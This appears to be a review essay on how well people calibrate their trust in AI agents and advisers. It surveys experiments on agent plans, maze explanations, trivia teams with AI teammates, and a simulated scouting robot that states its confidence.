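The agent handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. It wrote a numbered plan for each task and turned each main step into one action. The researchers picked the tasks so that three plans were good and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started, some could approve or change each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct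 outcome.

He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. Across the four groups, 75% to 97% of people had calibrated trust on tasks where the agent had planned well, compared with 3% to 27% on tasks where its plan was flawed. The gap arose because people trusted nearly every plan. The 127 people who could not edit plans trusted 87% of the good ones and 87% of the flawed ones, which is a d′ of zero.

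One flawed plan shows how this could happen. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan described both trades in sensible detail but put them under the same main step. Because the agent could take only one action per main step, it bought the euros and never made the second trade. A tutorial had explained the one-action limit, but most people reading the plan would reasonably conclude that the agent would make both trades.

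He et al. conclude that plausible plans misled people. This seems right but incomplete, since the quality of a plan was a poor guide to whether the agent would succeed. The table shows results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
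| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Weekday alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

The credit card plan left out a step for finding the full card number, yet the agent usually completed the task anyway. Someone who trusted that plan to give a correct outcome would usually have been right, but counted as miscalibrated. The plan for the trip to Japan was good, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who trusted it counted as calibrated and nearly always got the wrong trip. People's trust was no better calibrated to the agent's results, staying between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

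Letting people edit plans did not improve their calibration, and for the alarm task it was slightly worse. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one. Their edits raised the success rate for the currency trades from zero to between 10% and 13%, but also damaged plans that had been fine. Among people who could not change individual actions, the alarm task succeeded 95% of the time without plan editing and 75% with it.

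Being able to step in during the task helped more with the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan. By then the agent was proposing a specific itinerary that people could compare with the original request, though most of them still accepted the wrong one.

People with more control were also less confident. Editing lowered their confidence in the plans, and approving actions one by one lowered their confidence in the execution. They seem to have become more doubtful in general without getting better at telling which plans to doubt, so their trust was no better calibrated.

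Everyone saw a plan, so the experiment cannot show whether plans raised trust. People might have trusted the agent just as much without one. GPT-3.5-turbo is also much less capable than current models, which are less likely to make such simple mistakes.

Newer evidence suggests that the difficulty has persisted since that model. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser and keeps a written record of its steps. In one session, a participant who was ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the record, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, although the browser showed only two.

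To help people catch the agent's mistakes, they then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When 12 people used it to check the agent's answers, they found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old display (0.85 standard deviations). These estimates are rough because only 12 people took part.

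In a related study of alternative displays, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A flowchart of the agent's process was the least effective of the three displays. Checking the process can reveal, for example, that the agent never looked at a museum's opening hours, but not that it misread them.

People do step in when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an agent that wrote code. Participants readily noticed when the code failed the automatic checks, but they often missed faults that the checks did not catch, while feeling highly confident. Many checked the code themselves, but with general tests that could not have exposed the fault.

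## Following an agent's advice when it is sometimes wrong

Researchers can more easily study whether people check an agent's work, and whether checking helps, when the agent gives advice one decision at a time. In an advice study, an agent recommends a move or an answer, and nothing happens until the participant accepts or rejects it. The researchers know which recommendations are wrong, usually because they planted the errors. Researchers have also tested robot advisers this way, for instance in the reconnaissance missions that the next section covers.

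When an agent's advice is sometimes wrong, researchers can measure how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, though many studies report only one of these rates or combine them. The rates are hard to compare across tasks because someone who ignores the agent and guesses at random will agree with its wrong answer half the time when there are two possible answers and a quarter of the time when there are four.

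The best-known result from outside games comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people tasks that the AI did about as well as they did, and found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, found that people played chess better when a program explained its moves. But they studied whether a program that outplays its users can teach them, not whether users notice when it blunders. The study of empty chess explanations didn't test this either, since its agent never recommended a wrong move.

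### Mazes with a wrong exit

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) looked for conditions under which explanations help people reject wrong advice. They used mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed in pilot tests. Its usual explanation was a highlighted route from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the route.

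The researchers ran five studies with 731 people in total, and reused some of the data from earlier studies for comparison in later ones.

| Study | New participants | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50), with or without the highlighted route | The route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 170 | The route highlighted, or written out as "left, up, right" and so on | Less overreliance with the highlighted route in medium and large mazes |
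| 3 | 31 | Routes that stopped or changed colour at the wall | No overreliance when the colour changed |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | People gave up more in harder mazes, and more for highlighted routes than written ones |

In the large mazes of the first study, the estimated effect of the highlighted route was 1.74. This appears to be in log-odds, which would mean that the odds of accepting a wrong exit were almost six times higher without the route (95% interval roughly 2.4 to 16). Vasconcelos and colleagues do not report how often people accepted right suggestions, so people shown the route might have rejected more suggestions of every kind. But an exploratory analysis found that accuracy in the large mazes was also higher with the route. Since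 four in five suggestions were right, general distrust would probably have lowered accuracy, so this looks like better calibration.

The written directions made no clear difference compared with no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. This is mildly reassuring, because an explanation too tedious to check could have made people more trusting, but the researchers found no sign of that. In the medium mazes, however, the highlighted route's advantage on the model's scale was 1.63 over the written directions and only 0.92 over no explanation, so the written directions may have done slight harm there.

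In the third study, 15 people each saw three wrong suggestions, and nobody accepted any of the 45. A true overreliance rate of a few per cent could easily produce the same result. The researchers registered predictions beforehand for the other studies but not for this one.

In the fifth study, people could work with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits or also get an explanation for less pay. Their choices moved the explanation's price up or down until it settled. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. The stakes were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents. The pricing rule printed in the paper is also odd, because the pay for someone who always chose the explanation would fall from 50 credits to 25 and then climb back to 37.5. The direction of these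 differences is therefore safer to rely on than their size.

### When checking pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by treating overreliance as a choice. A person can accept the suggestion, solve the maze alone, or check the suggestion, and tends to choose, not necessarily consciously, the option that offers the most benefit for the effort.

A simple version of the account, with invented numbers, shows how it works. Let V be the value of a right answer, p the chance that the suggestion is right, s the effort of solving the maze and c the effort of checking the explanation. Effort and reward are in the same points. Assume that checking always exposes a wrong suggestion, and that the person then solves the maze correctly. The expected returns are:

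- Accept: pV
- Solve alone: V − s
- Check: V − c − (1 − p)s

The last term is there because a person who finds an error still has to solve the maze. Checking is better than accepting when

c < (1 − p)(V − s)

Suppose p is 80%. Solving a small maze takes 1 point of effort, and solving a large one takes 12. Checking a highlighted route takes 1 point in either, while checking written directions takes 2 in a small maze and 8 in a large one.

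| Maze and reward | Accept | Solve alone | Check highlighted route | Check written directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, 20 points | 16 | 19 | 18.8 | 17.8 |
| Large maze, 20 points | 16 | 8 | 16.6 | 9.6 |
| Large maze, 80 points | 64 | 68 | 76.6 | 69.6 |

In the small maze, people do best by solving it themselves, so an explanation changes little. In the large maze with the smaller reward, accepting the agent's advice is best unless the highlighted route is available. Written directions don't help because following them is too much work. With the larger reward, even solving the maze alone is better than accepting the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues found broadly this pattern.

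The formula also implies that people have less reason to check an agent as it improves, so they are more likely to miss its remaining errors. For example, if the AI is right 95% of the time, accepting its suggestion in the large maze is worth 19 points, while checking the highlighted route is worth 18.4. The studies did not test this implication because they kept the AI's accuracy fixed.

People act on how accurate they believe the agent is, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose the agent is right only half the time, but its fluent explanations convince the user that it is right 95% of the time. The user stops checking and earns an average of 10 points per maze instead of the 13 that checking would have earned. An explanation can make checking easier, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. Whether overreliance falls depends on which effect is larger.

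The maze studies mostly measured how explanations affected the effort of checking the AI's answers. To keep trust from influencing the results, the researchers called the answers "suggestions", said nothing about the AI's accuracy and gave no feedback during the test. Makers of real products usually do the opposite because they want people to trust their products.

The account is also a little too flexible, because almost any result will fit it if researchers decide afterwards how much effort checking took. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues found no benefit because one of their tasks, judging the sentiment of reviews, was too easy, while the explanations for another, law school admission questions, were too complicated. But Cohen and colleagues later found that written explanations helped people correct more of an AI's wrong answers on law school admission questions.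 The prices in the fifth study are a step towards measuring the effort of checking separately.

### Players who think they know the game

People may also ignore advice because they think they can do better without it. Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, tested this with 529 people playing the Diner's Dilemma, in which three diners eat out repeatedly and split the bill equally. Each orders either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. Lobster earns more in any single round, with 24 points against 20 if the other two order hotdogs, and 13.33 against 8.57 if they order lobster. But if the others copy you, everyone earns 20 points a round when you always order hotdogs and 13.33 when you always order lobster.

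The other two diners were programs that tended to copy the participant's last order, and how reliably they copied it changed between games. An adviser called the Dining Guru estimated these habits and recommended the dish with the higher expected score. Some participants also saw a bar chart of the expected points for each dish. The researchers created three levels of error by distorting the Guru's estimates, so it recommended the best dish in 78%, 68% or 60% of rounds. Participants chose the best dish 59% of the time, so even the worst version of the Guru was about as accurate as they were on average.

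Before playing, participants rated how familiar they were with games of this kind. After some training, they took an 11-question test on the rules and strategy. Those who claimed more familiarity tended to do worse on the test (a correlation of −0.30). They also reported more trust in the Guru but followed its advice less.

It is odd that these people reported higher trust but relied less on the Guru. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that they may have been polite in the survey, or may have thought the Guru was good but that they were better. It is also possible that some participants tended to agree with whatever they read. They would score high on both ratings, because participants gave both by agreeing or disagreeing with statements.

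Scores on the test had no direct effect on how often people followed the Guru. They had a small indirect effect, because people who knew the game better kept better track of the other diners' behavior, and those who kept better track followed the Guru more.

The bar-chart explanations did not change how often participants followed the agent's advice overall. They raised the rate from about 30% to about 40% among the quarter of participants who said they were least familiar with the game, but made no significant difference for the rest, including those who most overrated their knowledge.

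It is unclear whether even this increase improved calibration. Schaffer and colleagues counted a round as adherence if the participant's order matched the Guru's last recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. Adherence averaged only 33%, although random choices would have matched half of all recommendations. Participants had to move the mouse over the Guru to see its advice, so the low figure probably includes many rounds in which they never looked. The chart may have made inexperienced players consult the Guru more often, which would usually have helped them because the Guru was at least as good as the average player. But the researchers report no significant evidence that explanations made people more responsive to the Guru's error level.

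Requiring input from participants had a clearer effect. One version of the Guru made recommendations only after participants estimated how often the other diners copied them. Participants followed this version less when it made more errors, while their adherence to the automatic version hardly changed. Entering the estimates probably gave people a reason to think about the other diners for themselves.

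The paper also claims that explanations caused "automation bias", or too much trust in technology, among people who felt familiar with the game. Its evidence is that those in the top quarter for familiarity knew less about the current state of the game when they had the bar chart. But they did not follow the Guru significantly more, so distraction seems a better description than overtrust.

### Seven kinds of explanation and none

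*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared more types of explanation than any other study in this section. Its 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions that needed some common sense. In one, a hiker likes cool weather but has allergies when flowers bloom, and participants had to pick the best season for her to hike. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five of the 14 questions in the main part of the study.

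Participants saw one of seven types of explanation or none. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and when the agent was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer. Afterwards, participants rated how well they could understand and use the explanations ("explainability" in the table) and how much they trusted the agent.

| Explanation | Explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: what would make the second-best answer right | 177 | 64.7 |
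| Three similar past cases and their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant detail | 170 | 63.5 |
| Relevance scores for each detail | 167 | 61.8 |
| The share of experts who chose the answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| A decision tree with three true/false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| A probability for each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

Only counterfactuals scored significantly higher for explainability than no explanation (p = 0.012). Probabilities scored lower than every other type of explanation. Wording seems to matter here, because people preferred to see the share of experts who agreed (85%) in a sentence rather than in a table.

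No type of explanation significantly changed trust, how often people accepted right suggestions, how often they accepted wrong ones, or how many questions they got right. People who found the agent more explainable tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.56), but that does not mean the explanations caused the trust.

With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate effects. But the null result fits the cost-benefit account, because reading about three similar cases takes at least as long as working out when flowers bloom.

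Silva and colleagues also asked people after each suggestion whether they agreed with it. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw decision trees leaned towards agreeing (average 10.8), while those who saw relevance scores or the most relevant detail leaned towards disagreeing (about −13.6 for each). These differences were significant (p ≈ 0.02), though the test treated each person's answers as independent of one another. But all eight groups accepted wrong suggestions at similar rates, so decision trees may have made wrong answers sound better without making people choose them more often.

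The paper warns in its discussion of societal impact that several types of explanation may increase reliance on an agent even when the agent is wrong, but its own results contradict this.

### Trivia players with AI teammates

All of these participants were online workers with little reason to care about mazes or imaginary hikers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players competing in tournaments. The players teamed up with AI agents that other people had built for a competition, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best available.

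On some questions, teams raced to answer first, and each AI could answer for its team without asking. A team that answered wrong could lose points and be shut out of the question, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One AI interrupted a question about a "large-headed man" in a top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the AI.

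The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But teams muted later than the ideal point in 73% of cases. In another 18% they muted too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a game of twenty. The one team that lost points by muting was a strong team that muted too readily.

On other questions, the team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. One question was to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept that answer. Anyone who knows that the two elements are numbers 5 and 9 can easily check an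 explanation like the first AI's.

Gor and colleagues report that teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of cases, and in 3.9% they had a wrong answer and failed to adopt a right one.

The 1.7% covers only cases where the team started with the right answer. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or was unsure of it. Teams then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so they followed wrong advice in roughly 13% of all their decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues would have counted those cases as overreliance, because their measure included every wrong suggestion that people accepted. Accepting a doubtful answer may still have been sensible, since a team with no answer of its own had no right answer to give up.

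Agreement between teammates had a strong effect. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of the AIs gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were particularly prone to this. They generally tended to rely on the AIs too little, while weak teams tended to rely on them too much. This pattern is only suggestive because there were just nine teams, but it fits the Diner's Dilemma result that confident players ask for less help.

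One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. Teams cited an AI's explanation in only 4.4% of these decisions. They mostly cited agreement between the AIs (54.8%) or their own knowledge (35.0%).

Gor and colleagues also compared which features of explanations predicted right answers and which predicted the answers teams chose. Explanations for right answers tended to show an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, as judged by a language model. Teams tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Citing specific evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both right answers and teams' choices. A weak agent could therefore persuade people by quoting the question back to them, but confirming this would require an experiment, because everyone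 in the study saw explanations and the researchers did not vary their content.

When the AIs disagreed on hard questions, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The teams had watched the same agents succeed and fail for hours, which participants in most studies of explanations don't get to do.

### Planted errors and real ones

Everyone in these experiments except the trivia players received advice from a simulated adviser. The researchers could therefore fix the adviser's accuracy and know every right answer. But they also had to decide what an explanation would look like when the advice was wrong, and they made very different choices.

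Explanations helped people reject bad advice only in the mazes, where a wrong suggestion always came with a route through a wall. Silva and colleagues wrote explanations to support the agent's wrong answers. The Dining Guru's bar charts came from the same distorted estimates as its recommendations, so they favoured its bad recommendations. Only the maze explanations looked different when the adviser was wrong. The tasks differed in other ways too, but this difference would be enough to explain the results.

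Trained agents are probably more like the Dining Guru, since reward bars reproduce any mistake in the estimates behind an agent's choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare their highlighted route to a chess program showing the moves it expects to follow. But those moves can all be legal and still lead to a lost position, which only a good player would notice. How hard the moves are to check therefore depends on the user's skill, whereas mazes need no expertise, which is partly why the researchers chose them.

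The route that changed colour at the wall is even less like what a real agent would produce. A program that could tell where its route crossed a wall could look for another exit itself, without needing a person to catch the mistake. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few kinds of explanation that are much easier to check than the task is to do, and says, "Maybe we need to build some."

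Simulated errors are also distributed differently from real ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the wrong suggestions across mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that people would not notice a pattern. A trained agent's mistakes often follow a pattern that users can learn, such as clustering in situations that were rare in training. The trivia teams muted their AIs up to 30% more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music.

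Before recruiting anyone, researchers could collect a trained agent's wrong moves and count how many come with an explanation that a typical user could see was faulty. That count would set an upper limit on how much the explanations could help. If 30% of the wrong moves came with such an explanation, users who normally accept 70% of wrong moves would still accept 49% even if they caught every faulty explanation.

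## Working with robots of high and low ability

The most direct way to distinguish calibrated trust from inflated trust is to vary both the agent's ability and whether people get an explanation, but very few of the studies described so far did this. A group at the University of Southern California did, using a simulated robot that scouts buildings for danger. The robot also stated its confidence in its advice, a kind of explanation that requires no knowledge of how the robot works.

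### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, had people search a foreign town with a robot over three missions of eight buildings each. The robot searched each building first, using a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, and reported whether it was safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took about 30 seconds each to put on and take off, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it was killed, and the team had to search the whole town again.

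One version of the robot was always right. The other had a camera that failed to detect gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe, though it never made the opposite mistake. About 16.7% of its advice was wrong, and participants found out whenever they went inside. Each participant worked with one version throughout and received one of three kinds of message:

- The advice alone, such as "I think the place is safe."
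- The advice with a stated confidence, such as 78%.
- The advice with what each of the three sensors had picked up.

The table shows the results for 140 people, in groups of 18 to 31. Trust is a rating of the robot's ability out of 7.

| Robot and explanation | Trust | Followed the advice | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, none | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
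| Weak, stated confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Weak, sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Perfect, none | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Perfect, stated confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Perfect, sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

Both explanations significantly raised trust, correct decisions and mission success when the robot was weak, but made no significant difference to any measure when it was perfect.

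The trust ratings alone look like a clear case of inflation. Without explanations, people rated the perfect robot about two points higher than the weak one. When explanations stated the robot's confidence, the gap almost vanished (6.18 vs. 6.15) because trust in the weak robot rose so much. In simulated driving, by contrast, critical states made people treat the two agents more differently.

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people followed the weak robot's advice, but that figure mixes right advice with wrong advice. The two can be separated using the share of correct decisions, because a person decides correctly by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Suppose 16.7 of every 100 pieces of advice were wrong in each group. When the robot stated its confidence, people followed 84.6 pieces of advice per 100 and made 7.3 more correct decisions than that. This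 difference equals the number of wrong pieces they rejected minus the number they accepted, so they must have rejected 12 of the 16.7 and accepted 4.7. The other 79.9 pieces they followed were right, out of 83.3 right pieces in total.

| Weak robot's explanation | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% | 0.6 |
| Sensor readings | 91% | 34% | 1.8 |
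| Stated confidence | 96% | 28% | 2.3 |

These are estimates, because participants who died and restarted may have received more or fewer wrong reports. But the pattern is the same for any true share of wrong advice from 12% to 20%. Part of each d' also comes from the advice itself, since the weak robot's "dangerous" reports were always right and participants could learn to obey them.

Explanations therefore seem to have made people much better at telling the weak robot's right advice from its wrong advice. Someone who followed every report would have made 83.3% of decisions correctly, which is better than the group without explanations but not the two groups with them.

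Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the weak robot more because its explanations made it more useful. A scout that is sometimes wrong but indicates when to doubt it is a better teammate than one that gives no warning. However, participants were rating the robot's ability, which had not changed. If people who rated the weak robot about 6 out of 7 later worked with it without its explanations, they could enter dangerous buildings without the protective gear they needed.

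People who saw the robot's stated confidence also felt they understood how it made decisions. Wang and colleagues find this concerning, because a percentage gives no information about that process, and these participants could not have known that the camera was at fault. People who had the perfect robot also reported better understanding overall than people who had the weak one (5.84 vs. 4.80), so ratings of understanding may partly reflect how well the robot performed.

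The perfect robot was always right, so rejecting its advice was always a mistake. People rejected 12.2% of its advice when it stated its confidence and 6.6% when it gave only the advice. The difference was not significant, but it suggests that stating confidence may have a drawback, because a percentage below 100 gives people a reason to doubt correct advice.

### Two sensors or three

The same researchers published a larger set of results that year in a companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016). Most of its figures for the weak robot match those in the first paper, so the two almost certainly share participants and do not independently confirm each other. The companion paper also adds a fourth message, which gave readings from the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone.

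This shorter set of readings did not help. People with the weak robot rated their trust at 4.28 and made 74.0% of decisions correctly, almost the same as people who got no explanation. By the method above, they accepted about 59% of the wrong advice. When the camera detected no gunmen, they could not tell whether the building was empty or the camera had missed someone. A third reading, such as hostile voices on the microphone, could show which was true.

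The two-sensor message is a useful comparison because it was detailed, relevant and accurate about what the sensors had detected. If people trusted a robot more simply for explaining itself, this message should have raised trust too, but in the first round of the study it improved only people's ratings of how well they understood the robot. So at least some of the extra trust from the other explanations must have depended on whether they helped people decide. However, participants could learn on entering each building whether the advice had been right. Without that feedback, an unhelpful message might have been more persuasive.

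The companion paper also reveals two weaknesses in the comparison. The researchers collected data from the no-explanation and two-sensor groups first and from the other groups in a second round, so differences between the rounds might have affected the results. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. If the least motivated people dropped out of those groups, the groups' results would look better than they should.

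This is unlikely to account for the whole effect. The researchers assigned 25 people to the weak robot with a stated confidence and analysed 19. Even if the missing six had done no better than people who got no explanations, the group would have made about 87% of its decisions correctly instead of 91.9%.

### How a robot arrives at "76% confident"

The robot's program represents the mission as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to plan when relevant facts are hidden. The robot can't directly observe whether a building contains gunmen, so it uses sensor readings, which can be wrong, and a model of how often each sensor errs.

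In the following invented example, 30% of buildings contain gunmen and there are no other dangers. According to the robot's model, the camera detects gunmen 90% of the time when they are there and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe buildings. The microphone picks up hostile talk in 70% of dangerous buildings and 10% of safe ones. At one building, the camera detects nobody but the microphone picks up hostile talk. The robot then goes through these steps:

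1. It works out how likely it is that a building is dangerous and would produce these readings: 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.021.
2. It does the same for a safe building: 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.0665.
3. It divides the second figure by the sum of the two, which gives a 76% probability that the building is safe.
4. It chooses its advice. The robot in the study compared the expected rewards of each report, weighing its teammate's health against lost time. To keep things simple, suppose this one reports whichever state is more likely.
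5. It puts the advice and the probability into a ready-made sentence: the building is safe, and the robot is 76% confident.

If the microphone had picked up friendly talk instead, the same calculation would have given 98.5%. The robot calls the building safe in both cases, so a teammate who hears only the advice cannot tell them apart.

The percentage matters because one of the teammate's two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Wearing the gear adds a minute. If dying adds ten minutes of repeated searching, the gear is worth wearing whenever the chance of danger is above one in ten, so the teammate should ignore a "safe" report with a stated confidence below 90%. They should obey at 98.5% and disobey at 76%, even though the robot is probably right both times. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that participants could have adopted a rule of thumb, such as ignoring advice given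 with less than 75% confidence.

People can easily use a percentage like this, unlike the unlabelled numbers from the lava-field robots. But its accuracy depends on the model that produces it.

### When the robot's model leaves out the fault

If the camera breaks and never detects anyone, but the robot's model still assumes that it detects 90% of gunmen, the robot will treat a lack of detections as strong evidence of safety when it is no longer evidence at all. The table compares the robot's stated confidence with the true probability that the building is safe. The last row is for a robot with no microphone.

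| Readings | Stated confidence that the building is safe | True probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Camera clear, friendly talk | 98.5% | 87.5% |
| Camera clear, hostile talk | 76% | 25% |
| Camera clear, no microphone | 95.7% | 70% |

The stated confidence is too high in every row, but it is still useful in the second because the working microphone's readings conflict with the camera's and lower it below 90%. Out of 100 buildings, 30 contain gunmen, and the microphone picks up hostile talk in 21 of these. A teammate who wears the gear whenever the stated confidence is below 90% is protected in those 21 buildings and wears it needlessly in seven safe ones.

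In the other nine dangerous buildings, the teammate enters without protective gear after the robot states 98.5% confidence. If the robot's model had included the fault, the robot would have stated 87.5% in buildings with friendly talk, and the teammate would have worn the gear there. Without a microphone, the robot reports 95.7% at every building, and the teammate enters all 30 dangerous ones without gear. In that case, stating confidence would do harm if it persuaded someone to stop taking precautions.

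A robot can warn of a fault it has not modelled only if something else it measures disagrees with the faulty part. Wang and colleagues relied on this in their experiment, expecting the broken camera to produce conflicting readings that would lower the robot's confidence when its advice was wrong. Their results are good evidence that stated confidence works in a robot whose sensors overlap, but they do not show that it would work in one where a single faulty sensor determines the answer.

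Cancro and colleagues discuss partly closing this gap by stating separately how closely the present situation matches those in the agent's training. They argue that high confidence should count for nothing if the match is poor. This would help if the broken camera sent a black picture, but probably not if it sent a normal-looking picture of an empty room. Sanneman and Shah note that a robot may be good at its task but bad at explaining where it is likely to fail, so users also need to know how reliable its explanations are.

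### Learning to discount a robot's confidence

People might also learn to correct for an agent's misstated confidence if they find out often enough whether it was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI that judged which colour had the most dots in a short animation. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could not work out the answer and had to judge whether the AI was right from its stated confidence alone. They got feedback after each of 50 rounds.

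The AI was right half the time in every group, but the groups differed in how its confidence related to its answers. In the overconfident version, for example, right answers typically came with about 88% confidence and wrong ones with about 50%. In the reversed version, the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was higher.

| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first ten rounds | Correct judgments, last ten rounds |
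|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of its right ones (a d' of about 2.3). They had learned what the AI's numbers meant rather than becoming generally suspicious.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation that turns the stated confidence c into the accuracy v that a person expects:

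log [v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log [c / (1 − c)]

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in stated confidence. After each round, the model adjusts both according to how far the outcome differed from the person's expectation. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to about −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. At the start, people expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence and about 84% of the time when it stated 88%. By the end, they expected it to be right about 13% and 98% of the time, respectively.

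The reversed version was much harder. About 44% of that group still judged at most 60% of answers correctly in the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, these people were mostly ignoring the stated confidence rather than reversing it.

A teammate of the robot with the broken camera could in principle make the same kind of correction, since a higher stated confidence still means a safer building. But learning was easy in Li and Steyvers's study, where a perfect judge could have used the AI's confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time, and about 25 of the 50 answers were wrong. In the search missions, a participant who never had to start again would have met about four wrong reports in 24 buildings, and learning from one could be fatal. No one could learn to make this correction for a robot that states 95.7% confidence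 at every building, because experience would only teach them to trust it less in general.

### Robots that keep learning

A robot that learns during its missions is harder to work with, because what a teammate has worked out about it may soon be out of date. The same group addressed this problem with decision trees in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022). A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the camera is clear and then whether the talk is friendly, with a piece of advice at the end of each branch.

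*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes how a robot in one such study explained its advice. The robot used reinforcement learning, then built a decision tree to represent its current policy. It explained its advice by giving the path it had taken through the tree. A fuller explanation also described how the tree had changed after the robot's latest update, so a teammate could see both why the robot had called a building safe and whether it had learned from its last mistake.

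People who got the fuller explanation followed the robot's advice significantly more often than people who got only the path or no explanation, and they made significantly more correct decisions. The increase in compliance seems to have come from the robot's reports that people could go in without protective gear. This advice is riskier to follow, so more compliance was only desirable if the robot was usually right by then.

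The three versions of the robot had the same ability but differed in what they explained, so higher compliance counts as calibration only if people also rejected more of the wrong advice. The results are consistent with people understanding the robot better and therefore knowing better when to comply. But if the robot was usually right, people would also have made more correct decisions by accepting more of its advice, right or wrong.

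Explaining the path alone did less than explaining both the path and the change. Someone who remembers yesterday's mistake may not be reassured by a reason for today's advice, but might be reassured to learn that the robot has changed the rule behind the mistake. That reassurance would be justified if the new rule was better, but a robot can also learn the wrong lesson from one bad building.

### Trusted explanations and useful ones

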